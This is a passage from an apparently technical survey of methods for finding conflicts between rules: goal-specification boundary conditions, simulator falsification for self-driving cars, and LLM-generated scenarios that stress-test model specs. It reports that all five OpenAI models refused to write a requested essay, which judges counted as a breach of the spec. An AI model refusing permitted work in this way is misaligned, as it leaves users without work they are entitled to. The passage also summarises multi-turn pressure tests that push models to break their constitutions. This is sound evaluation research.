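They ran the program ten times on each of 16 case studies. It found at least one boundary condition in every case study and in 115 of the 160 runs, whereas the tableau method exceeded a three-hour limit on six case studies. Finding the first condition took an average of two seconds for the mine pump, 26 minutes for the London Ambulance Service and about two hours for a chip's communication bus. The search is not exhaustive, so a run that finds nothing does not show that the goals are free of conflicts. Luo, Wan and colleagues later reran the program on the same case studies in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021), and for six of them it found nothing in ten runs.

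Successful runs often found too many conditions. One run produced 129 for the ambulance service, which Degiovanni and colleagues reduced to eight by removing every condition that implied a more general one. Filtering was not enough for the mine pump, whose two goals clash when the water is high and methane is present. The standard repair requires the pump to run only if the water is high and there is no methane. After this repair, the genetic search still found 43 boundary conditions, and three remained after filtering. None of them can be a conflict in the sense used here, because the controller can always obey both goals by running the pump exactly when the water is high and no methane is present.

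### Why trivial conditions pass the test

The explanation is that a boundary condition may mention the agent's own actions, which a situation excludes. Consider this statement about the refund agent: "The agent refuses a valid refund on an unflagged account, or it pays on a flagged one." Each half describes an agent breaking a rule that it could have obeyed, yet the statement meets all three requirements:

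- R1 and R2 cannot both hold, because the first half breaks R1 and the second breaks R2.
- Without R1 the agent may refuse, and without R2 it may pay, so dropping either rule removes the contradiction.
- The statement is not the full negation of the rules, because it leaves out an agent that neither pays on a flagged account nor passes the case on.

It remains a boundary condition even after the shop adds the exception to R1 and no conflict between the two rules is left.

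Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, showed that such conditions are easy to produce. Their first method, SyntacBC, takes the statement "at least one goal is broken" and narrows one part of it. For the mine pump, this took 0.005 seconds, while Luo and colleagues' program took 22 minutes in the same test (Luo and colleagues had measured one minute). Xia and colleagues concluded that the results were hard to interpret and that the third requirement is too weak to exclude trivial conditions.

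They also proved that two of the case studies, a load balancer and a lift controller, have no boundary conditions, because in each system one goal already follows from the other goals and the domain facts. They blame a bug in the satisfiability checker for the boundary conditions that Luo and colleagues' program reported for these systems. The original genetic search used the same checker, so its results for the two systems are also doubtful.

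### Filters that remove repetition

Luo and colleagues wanted to remove conditions that describe the same conflict in different words. Their test takes two boundary conditions and removes from each the circumstances that the other covers. If the remainder of one is no longer a boundary condition, the other condition makes it redundant. If each makes the other redundant, the shorter one stays. The averages over ten runs show how much this removes:

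| Case study | Conditions found | After removing less general ones | After Luo and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 64.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| TCP network protocol | 53.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Mine pump | 40.7 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Lift | 28 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

A shorter list is easier to read, but the filter can keep the wrong condition. In the shop example, the real condition is a refund request for a recent purchase on a flagged account. If the filter removes the trivial statement's circumstances from this condition, only cases in which the agent does not pay remain. Those cases break R1 even if the shop drops R2, so they do not form a boundary condition. If the filter instead removes the real condition's circumstances from the trivial statement, what remains is still a boundary condition. The filter therefore keeps the trivial statement and discards the real condition. Xia and colleagues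 found the same problem in the mine pump example, where both filters preferred formulas close to the plain negation of the goals over "the water is high and methane is present".

Luo and colleagues also built their filter into the search. Whenever the program finds a condition, it adds the negation to the domain facts, so the next condition has to describe something else. These additions resemble the constraints learned in the four-candidate loop. The program can stop once the domain facts and all but one of the goals imply the remaining goal, because no boundary condition is then left. In nine case studies, all ten runs reached this point. For TCP, none did, and the search took 802 seconds, compared with 308 when the program filtered the conditions afterwards. In the other six case studies, the loop found nothing. Even when the search finishes properly, a trivial condition found early can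 hide a real one for the reason just given.

Xia and colleagues' second method, SemanticBC, tries to avoid trivial conditions by combining two sequences of events that each break a different goal. For the mine pump, one sequence has methane followed by a running pump, and the other has high water followed by a stopped pump. The method merges them and drops the state of the pump, the fact on which they differ. The resulting condition is high water and methane at the same moment, which leads to a broken goal whether or not the pump runs. Engineers can restrict the differences to facts that the system controls, which excludes meaningless conflicts over whether there is methane.

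SemanticBC found usable sequences in 13 of 15 case studies, taking from a few milliseconds to nearly five minutes. Its output can still be long, such as the 262 conditions it produced for one protocol that shares out access to a resource. Xia and colleagues judged the clarity of the results themselves, using two examples. In one, a lift receives a call while away from the floor and then never opens its door, although it could have travelled to the floor and opened it.

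### Ranking conflicts and asking whether the agent can avoid them

Another way to deal with a long list is to start with the most likely conflict. *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting* (Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues, 2018) estimates likelihood without data on how often events occur. For a given length, a program counts the sequences of states that the domain allows and calculates what share of them first reach the boundary condition at the last step. Counting takes about a second even for sequences of 1,000 steps, so finding the boundary conditions is the slow part.

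They tried this on six case studies. In the mine pump study, the share for high water together with methane fell from 22% at length one towards zero as the length increased. The share for a second, more complicated condition settled at 6.2%, so they advised engineers to deal with that condition first.

This advice is unreliable. The count treats all allowed sequences as equally likely, so in the shop a fraud flag would be about as common as no flag. Counting only first occurrences also gives common events a low score in long sequences, because they have nearly always happened before. Some of the published figures cannot be shares of first occurrences, since one TCP condition scores 33% at length one and 37.5% at each of lengths two and three, which adds up to more than 100%.

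Luo and colleagues found another problem with the second mine-pump condition. In four of the five cases it covers, the controller simply fails to run the pump when the water is high. After they removed those four, high water together with methane became the more likely conflict.

A better question may be whether the agent can avoid the condition. In their work on genetic search, Degiovanni and colleagues checked this with Ratsy, a program that tries to construct a controller for a given specification. A specification is *realisable* if some system can satisfy it however the environment behaves (*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, 2025). They found that a controller can always avoid the second condition but cannot always avoid high water together with methane. The likelihood ranking had therefore put first a condition that a well-designed controller never has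 to reach.

Cirelli, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2025), in *Unavoidable Boundary Conditions*, argue that the usual definition of a boundary condition is too weak, and they add realisability to it. In their experiments, the stricter definition reduced the number of conditions that existing methods report. In the shop example, a test of avoidability would reject the trivial statement, because the agent can choose to pay valid claims on unflagged accounts and refuse payment on flagged ones. The test would keep the case of the kettle customer, because the agent doesn't control the customer's request or the flag.

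Such a test can also remove conflicts that a tester wants to know about. For example, the dressing robot's curtain rules can clash, but a robot that receives only one request can avoid the clash by opening the curtains early.

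## Searching a simulator for situations in which rules clash

A solver needs formulas for the rules, the world and everything the agent can do. Nobody can write such formulas for a self-driving car whose behaviour depends on neural networks, camera images and tyre grip. But engineers can run the car's software in a simulator and change the traffic around it until the car breaks a rule. This is called *falsification*. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a systematic search for inputs that make a system violate its specification.

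*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a clash between driving rules on a real road. A Waymo car met a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road. The car could not both avoid the rider and keep its lane, so it swerved and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic.

### Scoring how nearly a car breaks a rule

A yes-or-no verdict gives a search little guidance, because a car that misses a cyclist by 10 centimetres gets the same verdict as one on an empty road. Testers therefore score each rule with a number that is positive if the car obeys, negative if it doesn't, and near zero if it was close. *Signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about values that change over time, provides such a score, called *robustness*:

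| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The distance is at least 5 metres now | Distance minus 5 |
| Both A and B hold | The smaller of the two scores |
| A always holds | The lowest score of A during the run |
| A holds at some point | The highest score of A during the run |

If a car is 30, then 12, then 7 metres from the next vehicle, "always at least 5 metres" scores 2.

A good score keeps changing after the car has broken a rule. For the rule that a car must stay on the road, Chang and colleagues measure how much of the car's area is off the road. This area stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so they add the square of the car's distance to the road.

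### Two rules and a van across the lane

Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres from any vehicle ahead in its lane, and must not cross a solid line. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, lists both kinds of rule among the constraints that a car's planning software can enforce directly.

The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a solid line on its left and a wall on its right, when a van pulls out and blocks the lane. The optimiser can change only the gap between the car and the van when the van pulls out. The software under test always brakes at 4 m/s², so the car needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The score for the second rule is the distance in metres from the car's left side to the line, which is 0.8. A swerve of 2 metres to the left would lower the score to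 −1.2.

The optimiser starts with a gap of 70 metres and keeps any change that lowers the distance score:

| Gap | Distance score of the tested software | Best distance score without crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 15 | 40 |
| 60 m | 5 | 30 |
| 52 m | −3 | 22 |
| 28 m | −5 (collision) | −2 |

The software breaks the distance rule at 52 metres, and a falsifier would report a failure. But the two rules do not conflict here. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s², which would stop it within 25 metres, well short of the van and without crossing the line, so the failure is due to the software's poor driving.

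The two rules conflict only if full braking is not enough. At a speed of v metres per second, this happens when the gap is less than v²/16 + 5 metres, which is 30 metres at 20 metres per second. At that speed, the software is at fault for any gap from 30 metres up to 55, because full braking would have been enough. Below 30 metres, no manoeuvre obeys both rules. The car could have avoided the conflict by driving more slowly beforehand, but neither rule required it to.

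A falsifier that stops at the first broken rule would never reach the conflict. Even if it continued, the distance score would not help, because every gap of 50 metres or less ends in a collision and scores −5. Adding the speed of impact would make shorter gaps score lower, but the score would still measure how badly this particular software drives.

### Searching for a manoeuvre that obeys both rules

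To find conflicts, a tester needs a score that does not depend on the software under test. For a situation s, let ρ₁(s, a) and ρ₂(s, a) be the scores of the two rules if the car performs manoeuvre a. The score of the situation is then

C(s) = maxₐ min( ρ₁(s, a), ρ₂(s, a) )

C(s) is the best result that any manoeuvre in situation s can achieve on whichever rule it satisfies less well. If C(s) is negative, the rules conflict in s. One search varies the traffic to lower C, and for each candidate situation a second search varies the steering and braking to find the best manoeuvre. The two searches alternate, as the two solvers do in the earlier search loops.

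Unlike a solver, the second search cannot prove that no manoeuvre obeys both rules. With a gap of 31 metres, for example, the car can obey both only by braking immediately at 7.7 m/s² or harder, and a search that tries manoeuvres at random could easily miss that option.

A proof has to cover every manoeuvre, as the formula for stopping distance does in the van example. In more complicated traffic, *reachability analysis* can calculate a region that contains every position the car could reach at each moment. If no part of that region is compatible with the rules at some moment, the car cannot obey them. Finding a compatible part doesn't prove that the car can obey them, because the region may include positions that the car cannot really reach. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) combines this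 kind of analysis with an SMT solver to determine whether and how a car can repair a planned path that breaks traffic rules.

Even a proof applies only to the simulated car. If the real car can brake at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the threshold drops from 30 metres to about 27, and the witness at 28 metres is spurious.

The search also needs a rule that requires the car to go somewhere, because a parked car can obey both of the others. *SanDRA* (2025) reports a milder form of this problem in a system that uses a language model to choose a car's manoeuvres. Checking the manoeuvres against formal traffic rules made the car keep a safe distance more reliably but caused more emergency braking, so the car did not travel as far.

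### Rulebooks and the pairs they leave unranked

Some engineers assume from the start that a car will sometimes have to break a rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method based on this assumption, used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Under this method, no situation counts as impossible to handle, because a car that faces only bad outcomes must still choose one.

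A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule assigns a number to every possible outcome, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

In one of their examples, a car can't stop before an obstacle but can steer around it across a double solid line. Avoiding collisions has priority, so the car crosses the line. In the van example, ranking the distance rule above the line rule would have the same effect, so the situation with a 28-metre gap would no longer be a witness.

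A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car approaches an obstacle and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Past the obstacle within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Around the obstacle | No | Yes | No |
| Around it by a longer route | No | Yes | No |

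Avoiding blockage has the highest priority, and keeping the path short has the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle are not ranked against each other. Driving straight ahead is therefore the worst path, and the shorter way around is better than the longer one, but the priorities don't determine whether the car should pass within the lane or go around.

Censi and colleagues consider it useful for developers to be free to leave rules unranked. But two unranked rules conflict, in the sense used here, when every path breaks one of them, because no priority settles the choice. If lane keeping ranked higher than clearance, the car would pass within the lane, and if clearance ranked higher, it would go around. A tester with a rulebook can therefore begin the search with unranked pairs.

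Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules. These have more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders, which makes ranking every pair hard, so the team ranked groups of rules instead. Their order agreed with people's preferences between two ways of driving in about 81% of cases, close to the typical 84% agreement between an individual judge and the majority.

One disagreement involved pedestrians who walked close to the car. The rulebook favoured sudden manoeuvres, such as a lane change, to keep clear of them, while most people preferred the car to stay on course. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) also argues that the priority of traffic rules has to depend on the situation.

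### Searching for several violations at once

A single simulation can take a minute or more, so the search must choose scenarios carefully. Viswanadha and colleagues use Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes with adjustable values, together with a search tool called VerifAI. Their sampler divides the range of each value, such as another car's speed, into buckets. After t simulations, it picks the bucket with the highest value of

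share of failures + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that bucket. After 100 simulations, a bucket with 20 failures in 40 tries gets 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. A bucket with one failure in five tries gets 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the sampler tries it next. The second term makes it explore neglected buckets instead of repeating the failures it already knows.

In one experiment, the tested car and five others approached a four-way intersection. The five objectives were to stay at least 5 metres from each of the other cars. When the researchers ranked the objectives, the search found violations of four when it ran one simulation at a time and of all five when it ran several in parallel. Without a ranking, the corresponding numbers were three and four. When they merged the objectives so that only a violation of all five counted, a different sampler found no such violation, probably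 because it could not learn from partial success.

Merging the rules' scores can hide progress even when the scores are graded. In the van example, the smaller of the two scores stays at 0.8 for every gap above 55.8 metres, because the car is always 0.8 metres from the line. Shortening the gap from 70 metres to 60 would therefore leave the merged score unchanged.

Violating all five objectives does not prove that they conflict, since the car might have been able to keep its distance from every other vehicle by waiting outside the intersection. The same caution applies to Chang and colleagues' tests of two driving programs in 227 scenarios, 27 of them based on collision reports. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of the simulations broke at least one rule. But the rules include passenger comfort and staying near the centre of the lane, so a run that broke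 a rule was not necessarily dangerous.

In another of their scenarios, which is more informative, the tested car drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turns left. In one run, the car fails to yield and collides with the vehicle. In another, it swerves to avoid a collision but leaves its lane and the road. These runs suggest that avoiding a collision may clash with staying in the lane, but confirming this would require checking whether another manoeuvre, such as braking earlier, could have satisfied both rules.

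### Driving features that override one another

Cars often have several automatic features that control the same brakes. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) tested two versions of a system from the company IEE. One feature follows the car ahead, another responds to traffic signs, a third protects pedestrians, and a fourth brakes for other obstacles. The car-following feature may signal the car to accelerate while the pedestrian feature signals it to brake. An *integration component* chooses between the features' commands.

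The search varied the starting positions and speeds of the two cars and the pedestrian, the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign, and the amount of fog. It had a separate objective for each combination of a branch in the integration component's code and a safety requirement. The score for each objective shows how far a test has got:

| Score | Progress of the test |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | It has not yet reached the branch |
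| Above 1, up to 2 | It has reached the branch but caused no unsafe override |
| Above 0, up to 1 | It has caused an unsafe override, but the car still meets the requirement |
| 0 | It has caused an unsafe override, and the car violates the requirement |

For example, an override is unsafe if the pedestrian feature commands 80% braking but the integration component sends only 40% to the brakes. A genetic algorithm evolved the tests and, for each objective not yet achieved, kept the test that came closest to achieving it.

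The researchers also had to distinguish bad combinations from faulty features. They counted a failure as an interaction only if the feature responsible for the requirement could meet it when running alone in the same test. They ran each search 20 times for 12 hours and found these average numbers of interaction failures:

| What the search tried to achieve | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach branches, cause unsafe overrides and violate requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |
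| Reach branches and violate requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Reach branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All three searches reached every branch, so complete code coverage was a poor guide to finding these failures. Also searching for unsafe overrides more than doubled the number of failures found. All three searches used the same algorithm, so the comparison is only of their objectives.

Experts at IEE reviewed four randomly chosen failures, none of which they had known about, and identified changes to the integration component that would prevent them. Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues later worked on automating such repairs in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020).

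These four failures were probably mistakes in the priorities, not conflicts between the safety requirements, since a better choice between commands could prevent them. Testing a single feature alone is not enough to establish this, because the pedestrian feature might save the pedestrian but violate another requirement.

### Intersection tests that come with a solution

Karimi and Duggirala (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Test-cases of Increasing Complexity for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, make sure that a car can pass each test before they use it. They start with a solvable test and add other cars to make it harder. For each new test, their program finds two ways for the tested car to drive. One passes the old test but violates the right of way of an added car, which proves that the new test is harder. The other passes the new test, which proves that the car can obey the rules.

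The program generates these tests in three steps:

1. A simulated controller steers each car along the centre of its lanes, which gives a path that the car can physically follow.
2. A solver for *answer set programming*, a kind of logic programming that can list every solution allowed by a set of rules, chooses the order in which the cars stop, enter and leave. The traffic rules come from California's vehicle code.
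3. An SMT solver finds speeds that produce this order without exceeding the limits on acceleration. If it finds none, or if the cars would collide, the program tries another order.

Karimi and Duggirala first tried random sampling with Scenic, which found no solutions. Right of way depends on the order of a few events, and most small changes in speed leave that order unchanged. A random search can therefore produce many situations that are equivalent under the rules.

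They ran the tests in the CARLA driving simulator with its built-in autopilot, and again with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an Intel method that restricts the autopilot's actions:

| Test | Autopilot | Autopilot with RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Four-way stop, one other car | Passed | Passed |
| Four-way stop, two other cars | Failed | Passed |
| Four-way stop, three other cars | Failed | Failed |
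| T-intersection | Failed | Passed |
| Y-intersection | Failed | No result (software crash) |

Each test has a known solution, so the failures in the table are the autopilot's fault. To find conflicts, a tester would instead look for tests without a solution. If the answer set solver finds no order of events that obeys all the rules, it has proved that none exists for those paths. Karimi and Duggirala's program searches for both ways of driving at the same time, so the tester would have to search for the passing one separately.

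Such a search might find a conflict involving the California rule for all-way stops, under which the driver on the left must yield to the car on the right when two cars enter at the same time. If four cars arrive together, one from each direction, each has another on its right, so each must yield. They can all obey the rule by waiting, so there is a conflict only if they must also reach their destinations.

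A simulation may also fail to produce the situation the tester intended. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) generate highway scenarios from a simplified model and run them in CARLA. A monitor then checks separately whether the run matched the intended scenario and whether the car met the requirement. If another car changes lanes too late, for example, the run may reveal a different failure, but it is not evidence about the conflict the tester wanted to test.

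### Recent tests against traffic law

Newer tools use machine learning to find violations of traffic law. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each law into a description of how a car might break it. The program groups laws that apply to the same part of the road, such as those about yellow and red lights at a stop line, and searches for violations of them together. In tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software, it produced all ten types of violation in an average of 5.1 minutes each. The best earlier tool, VioHawk, produced nine types in an average of 9.0 minutes each.

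*ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to write scenarios in which Apollo is likely to break the law. The training reward combines the robustness score with a language model's estimate of how serious and how common each violation is. ROMAN found violations of all 81 formulas used, which were based on Chinese traffic law. At intersections of two-way roads, its scenarios caused an average of 6.4 violations each, compared with 5.9 and 4.1 for two earlier tools.

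These tools do not check whether the car could have obeyed the law, so a scenario with many violations may contain no conflict between rules. Some reported violations may also come from formulas that turn a permission into a duty. Chinese law permits a car to turn right at a red light if it does not obstruct anyone, but an example formula from Chi and colleagues requires the car to speed up and go, so a car that waits violates the formula even though it obeys the law.

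## Using language models to write conflict scenarios and check rule texts

Broad principles for chatbots are hard to turn into the formulas or scores that solvers and simulators need, but a language model can work with them as written. Testers can have a model write situations in which two principles conflict, then observe how other models respond. They can also have a model check the rules themselves for conflicts.

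### Scenarios built from pairs of values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, built scenarios from pairs of values instead of rules. They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user question that could be answered only by trading one value against the other.

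One of the pairs was task adherence and business optimisation. In the resulting scenario, a user is about to address the company's board and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. The assistant must either promise a saving that nobody can guarantee or disobey the user by adding a warning.

Many first drafts were too mild to force a choice, so Zhang and colleagues had the model rewrite each question twice, with the user strongly favouring a different value each time. Three versions of each of the 150,000 questions would total 450,000, and over 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete texts. They used three models to write the questions because each tended towards its own style and topics.

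The refund shop could do the same with "customer satisfaction" and "fraud prevention", but the prompt would not include R1 or R2, so the model might write about a purchase from last year, to which R1 does not apply. If the rules are short, a tester can avoid this by giving the model both rules and asking for a situation in which both triggers hold.

### Scoring disagreement among twelve models

Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered the questions. To compare their answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote two scales for each scenario, one for each value. Each scale described seven possible ways to answer, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). Claude 4 Opus then matched each model's answer to a point on both scales. Zhang and colleagues used this method because models give inconsistent results when asked directly for a number.

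The disagreement score of scenario x among a set of models M is

D(x, M) = max( SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2 )

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. A scenario counts as high in disagreement if D is at least 1.5. Scores that all lie within two points of each other cannot reach this threshold, so at least two models must be three or more points apart.

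If six of the twelve models score 2 and the other six score 5, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5 and the scenario qualifies. If eleven models score 6 and one scores 1, it is about 1.4 and the scenario does not qualify. When only one model's score differs, the scenario qualifies only if that score is at the opposite end of the scale from all the others.

About 300,000 of the scenarios differed enough from one another to produce different behaviour in the models, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000 of these. After Zhang and colleagues removed similar scenarios more strictly, they had 43,960 with high disagreement among all twelve models and 26,295 with high disagreement among the five from OpenAI.

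### Scenarios in which every model fails

Disagreement alone does not involve any rules. To connect it with a rule text, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's Model Spec and the five OpenAI models. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the whole document, a scenario and one answer, and decided whether the answer was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers checked 1,000 scenarios of each kind:

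| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to conflicts. If one model refuses, another complies and a third does half of what the user asked, at least one of the answers should satisfy a consistent rule text. If none does, there may be no acceptable answer. The five answers stand in for "every available action" in the definition of a conflict, but they are a small sample, and a sixth might obey all the rules.

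In the table, the share of scenarios that all five models failed rises from 1.1% to 5.1%, but most of this rise may come from harder scenarios, in which each model fails more often, rather than from defects in the text. Among scenarios in which at least one model failed, all five failed in about 5% of the random ones (1.1 out of 23.9) and about 6% of those that divided the models (5.1 out of 82.1).

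Zhang and colleagues found contradictions when they read some of the flagged cases. In one, the user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Providing it would break the safety restrictions, and refusing would violate the principle of assuming good intentions. The researchers present such cases as examples and don't give a rate of confirmed conflicts.

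All five models can also fail in the same way. Every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that refusing violated the principles that no topic is off limits and that the model should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The Model Spec has a similar example in which the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral objections.

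Because all five responses were refusals, the compliance check tested only refusing. The failed check could mean that the text is sound and the models wrongly refused an essay the rules allow, or that the text contains a conflict because its principles on factual accuracy forbid the essay. To find out which, someone has to examine whether writing the essay would have followed the rules.

### Judges that read the same rule differently

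The three judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. On average, two judges gave the same verdict on 72% of the answers. Judges who flagged answers at random, at the average rate of 40%, would already agree on 52%. *Fleiss' kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

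A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues call 0.42 moderate. Because the judges do not fully agree, the voting rule greatly affects the measured failure rate. In the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models most strongly, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

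Most of the disagreements between judges came from different readings of the Model Spec, not from oversights. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The Model Spec requires factual accuracy. One judge, o3, passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it because leaving out two established theories made the curriculum inaccurate.

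In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for single rules. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution, its document on how Claude should behave, as plain requirements, and had five open models judge answers from real chats against each one. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the chats. For a rule about recognising a universal right to equality, this happened in over 85% of chats. The judges were mid-sized models that are now well behind the best, so current models may agree more often.

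The five judges usually disagreed less when they were all told to interpret a rule the same way, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. The refund shop could do this for R4 by stating that "reveal" means naming the flag and does not include hints. The shop still has to choose which reading it wants.

Judges can also disagree because they combine several principles into one verdict in different ways. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes applying the same principles by different procedures, such as a majority vote of the principles, a fixed priority order, or a language model that reads the whole list. If the results differ, none of the procedures is necessarily wrong, and the difference measures how much the written text leaves open.

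### Studies of what models prioritise

Other researchers have written value-conflict scenarios to learn how models rank values, as in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026). Xie and colleagues describe this study as showing that a detailed ranking can bring models' behaviour closer to that ranking. According to *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), stating the ranking in the model's instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. When Mahajan and colleagues tried this with 16 values, it rarely helped and often did harm.

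For someone repairing a rule text, these results concern a different problem from the one Zhang, Sleight and colleagues studied. Declaring a priority removes a conflict from the text even if the agent doesn't obey it. Liu, Ghate and colleagues' figures suggest that an agent with many ranked principles may still behave as if they were unranked.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) chose their pairs more deliberately in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They took 12 pairs of opposed values, such as power and universalism, from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz. For each pair they wrote three templates, for public, professional and personal life. A language model filled in the templates to produce 1,440 questions. Twelve pairs cover far fewer kinds of tension than 150,000, but a reader can check that the values in each pair really are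 opposed.

The ten models in the study expressed different priorities in concrete dilemmas than in a questionnaire. In the dilemmas, all ten gave more weight to concern for people close to oneself and respect for tradition, and nine gave less weight to conformity. Their answers also depended on the role they were given. In a dilemma about mass surveillance, a model asked to argue as a security official leaned towards security, and one asked to argue as a civil-rights activist leaned towards privacy. For 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the role supported it, lower with no role and lowest when the role opposed it. A scenario's wording can therefore create or remove disagreement between models while the rules stay the same.

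The permitted answers also matter. Mahajan and colleagues compared questions that force a choice between two values with questions that also allow "equal preference" or "depends". When 24 models compared values in the abstract, every model gave one of these extra answers at least 48% of the time, and some always did. Forced choices are a poor way to look for rule conflicts because they remove actions that might obey both rules. For example, if R1 allowed five days for payment, a question that offered only "pay now" and "refuse" would leave out passing the case on and paying later.

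### Why disagreement is indirect evidence

Models can disagree about a scenario even if the rule text is flawless. OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target that its systems have not fully reached and towards which it keeps adjusting them (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Xie and colleagues add that the document and the models change on separate schedules, and that nobody outside the company knows which version OpenAI used to train a given model. A model that violates the current text may therefore have been following an earlier version.

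The opposite error is to miss a conflict because it leaves behaviour unchanged. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) took 12 rules for writing small programs and wrote an opposing rule for each. Adding the opposing rule had no effect on the code in 10 of the 12 cases. A tester who looked only at the programs would have concluded that the rules were compatible.

Tests of single rules can also expose conflicts between rules. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197, and pressures models to break them over several turns of conversation. Semafor's article on the tests of Anthropic's document, *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), reports that the document's rules sometimes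 conflicted, for example when someone instructed the AI to lie. A breach in such a test is weak evidence against the model until somebody has checked whether the document ranks honesty above the instruction.

### Requiring an argument for every reported conflict

Xie and colleagues' program, VeriSpec, avoids these problems by examining only the text. They applied it to the August 2026 version of the Model Spec, which already contained 279 short codes marking individual principles. A coding agent added 126 more for principles without one. This produced 405 rules in ordinary language, each with a trigger, a response and a level of authority. The program also attached material from elsewhere in the document that helps interpret each rule, such as exceptions, worked examples and advice on trade-offs.

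The program first sorts the rules into groups, because comparing every rule with every other would waste most of the effort on unrelated pairs. Language models proposed topics, such as "when to decline a request" or "keeping to an output format", and a yes-or-no test for whether a rule belongs to each topic. A rule can have several topics. Rules with the same topic and the same level of authority form a group, and the program merges small groups that share rules or refer to the same passages. A merged group can contain rules with different topics, such as the two in the code example, one about changes to a user's text and the other about output format. The final 32 groups had 5 to 26 rules each.

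Claude Opus 5 then read each group five times. It could report a conflict only if it supplied three things:

- a concrete situation in which both rules apply
- an argument that no response could satisfy both
- an argument that the exceptions, examples and other context do not resolve the problem

These requirements correspond to the parts of the formal definition of a conflict, but use written arguments instead of a solver's proof. The second requirement would prevent a plausible but false report that R3 and R4 contradict each other, because without R2 the agent can satisfy both by keeping the case.

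VeriSpec reported 13 candidates. Two people examined each one independently and discussed any on which they differed. They confirmed five. Xie and colleagues also ran simpler versions with the same model and the same number of attempts:

| What the model read | Three-part report required | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
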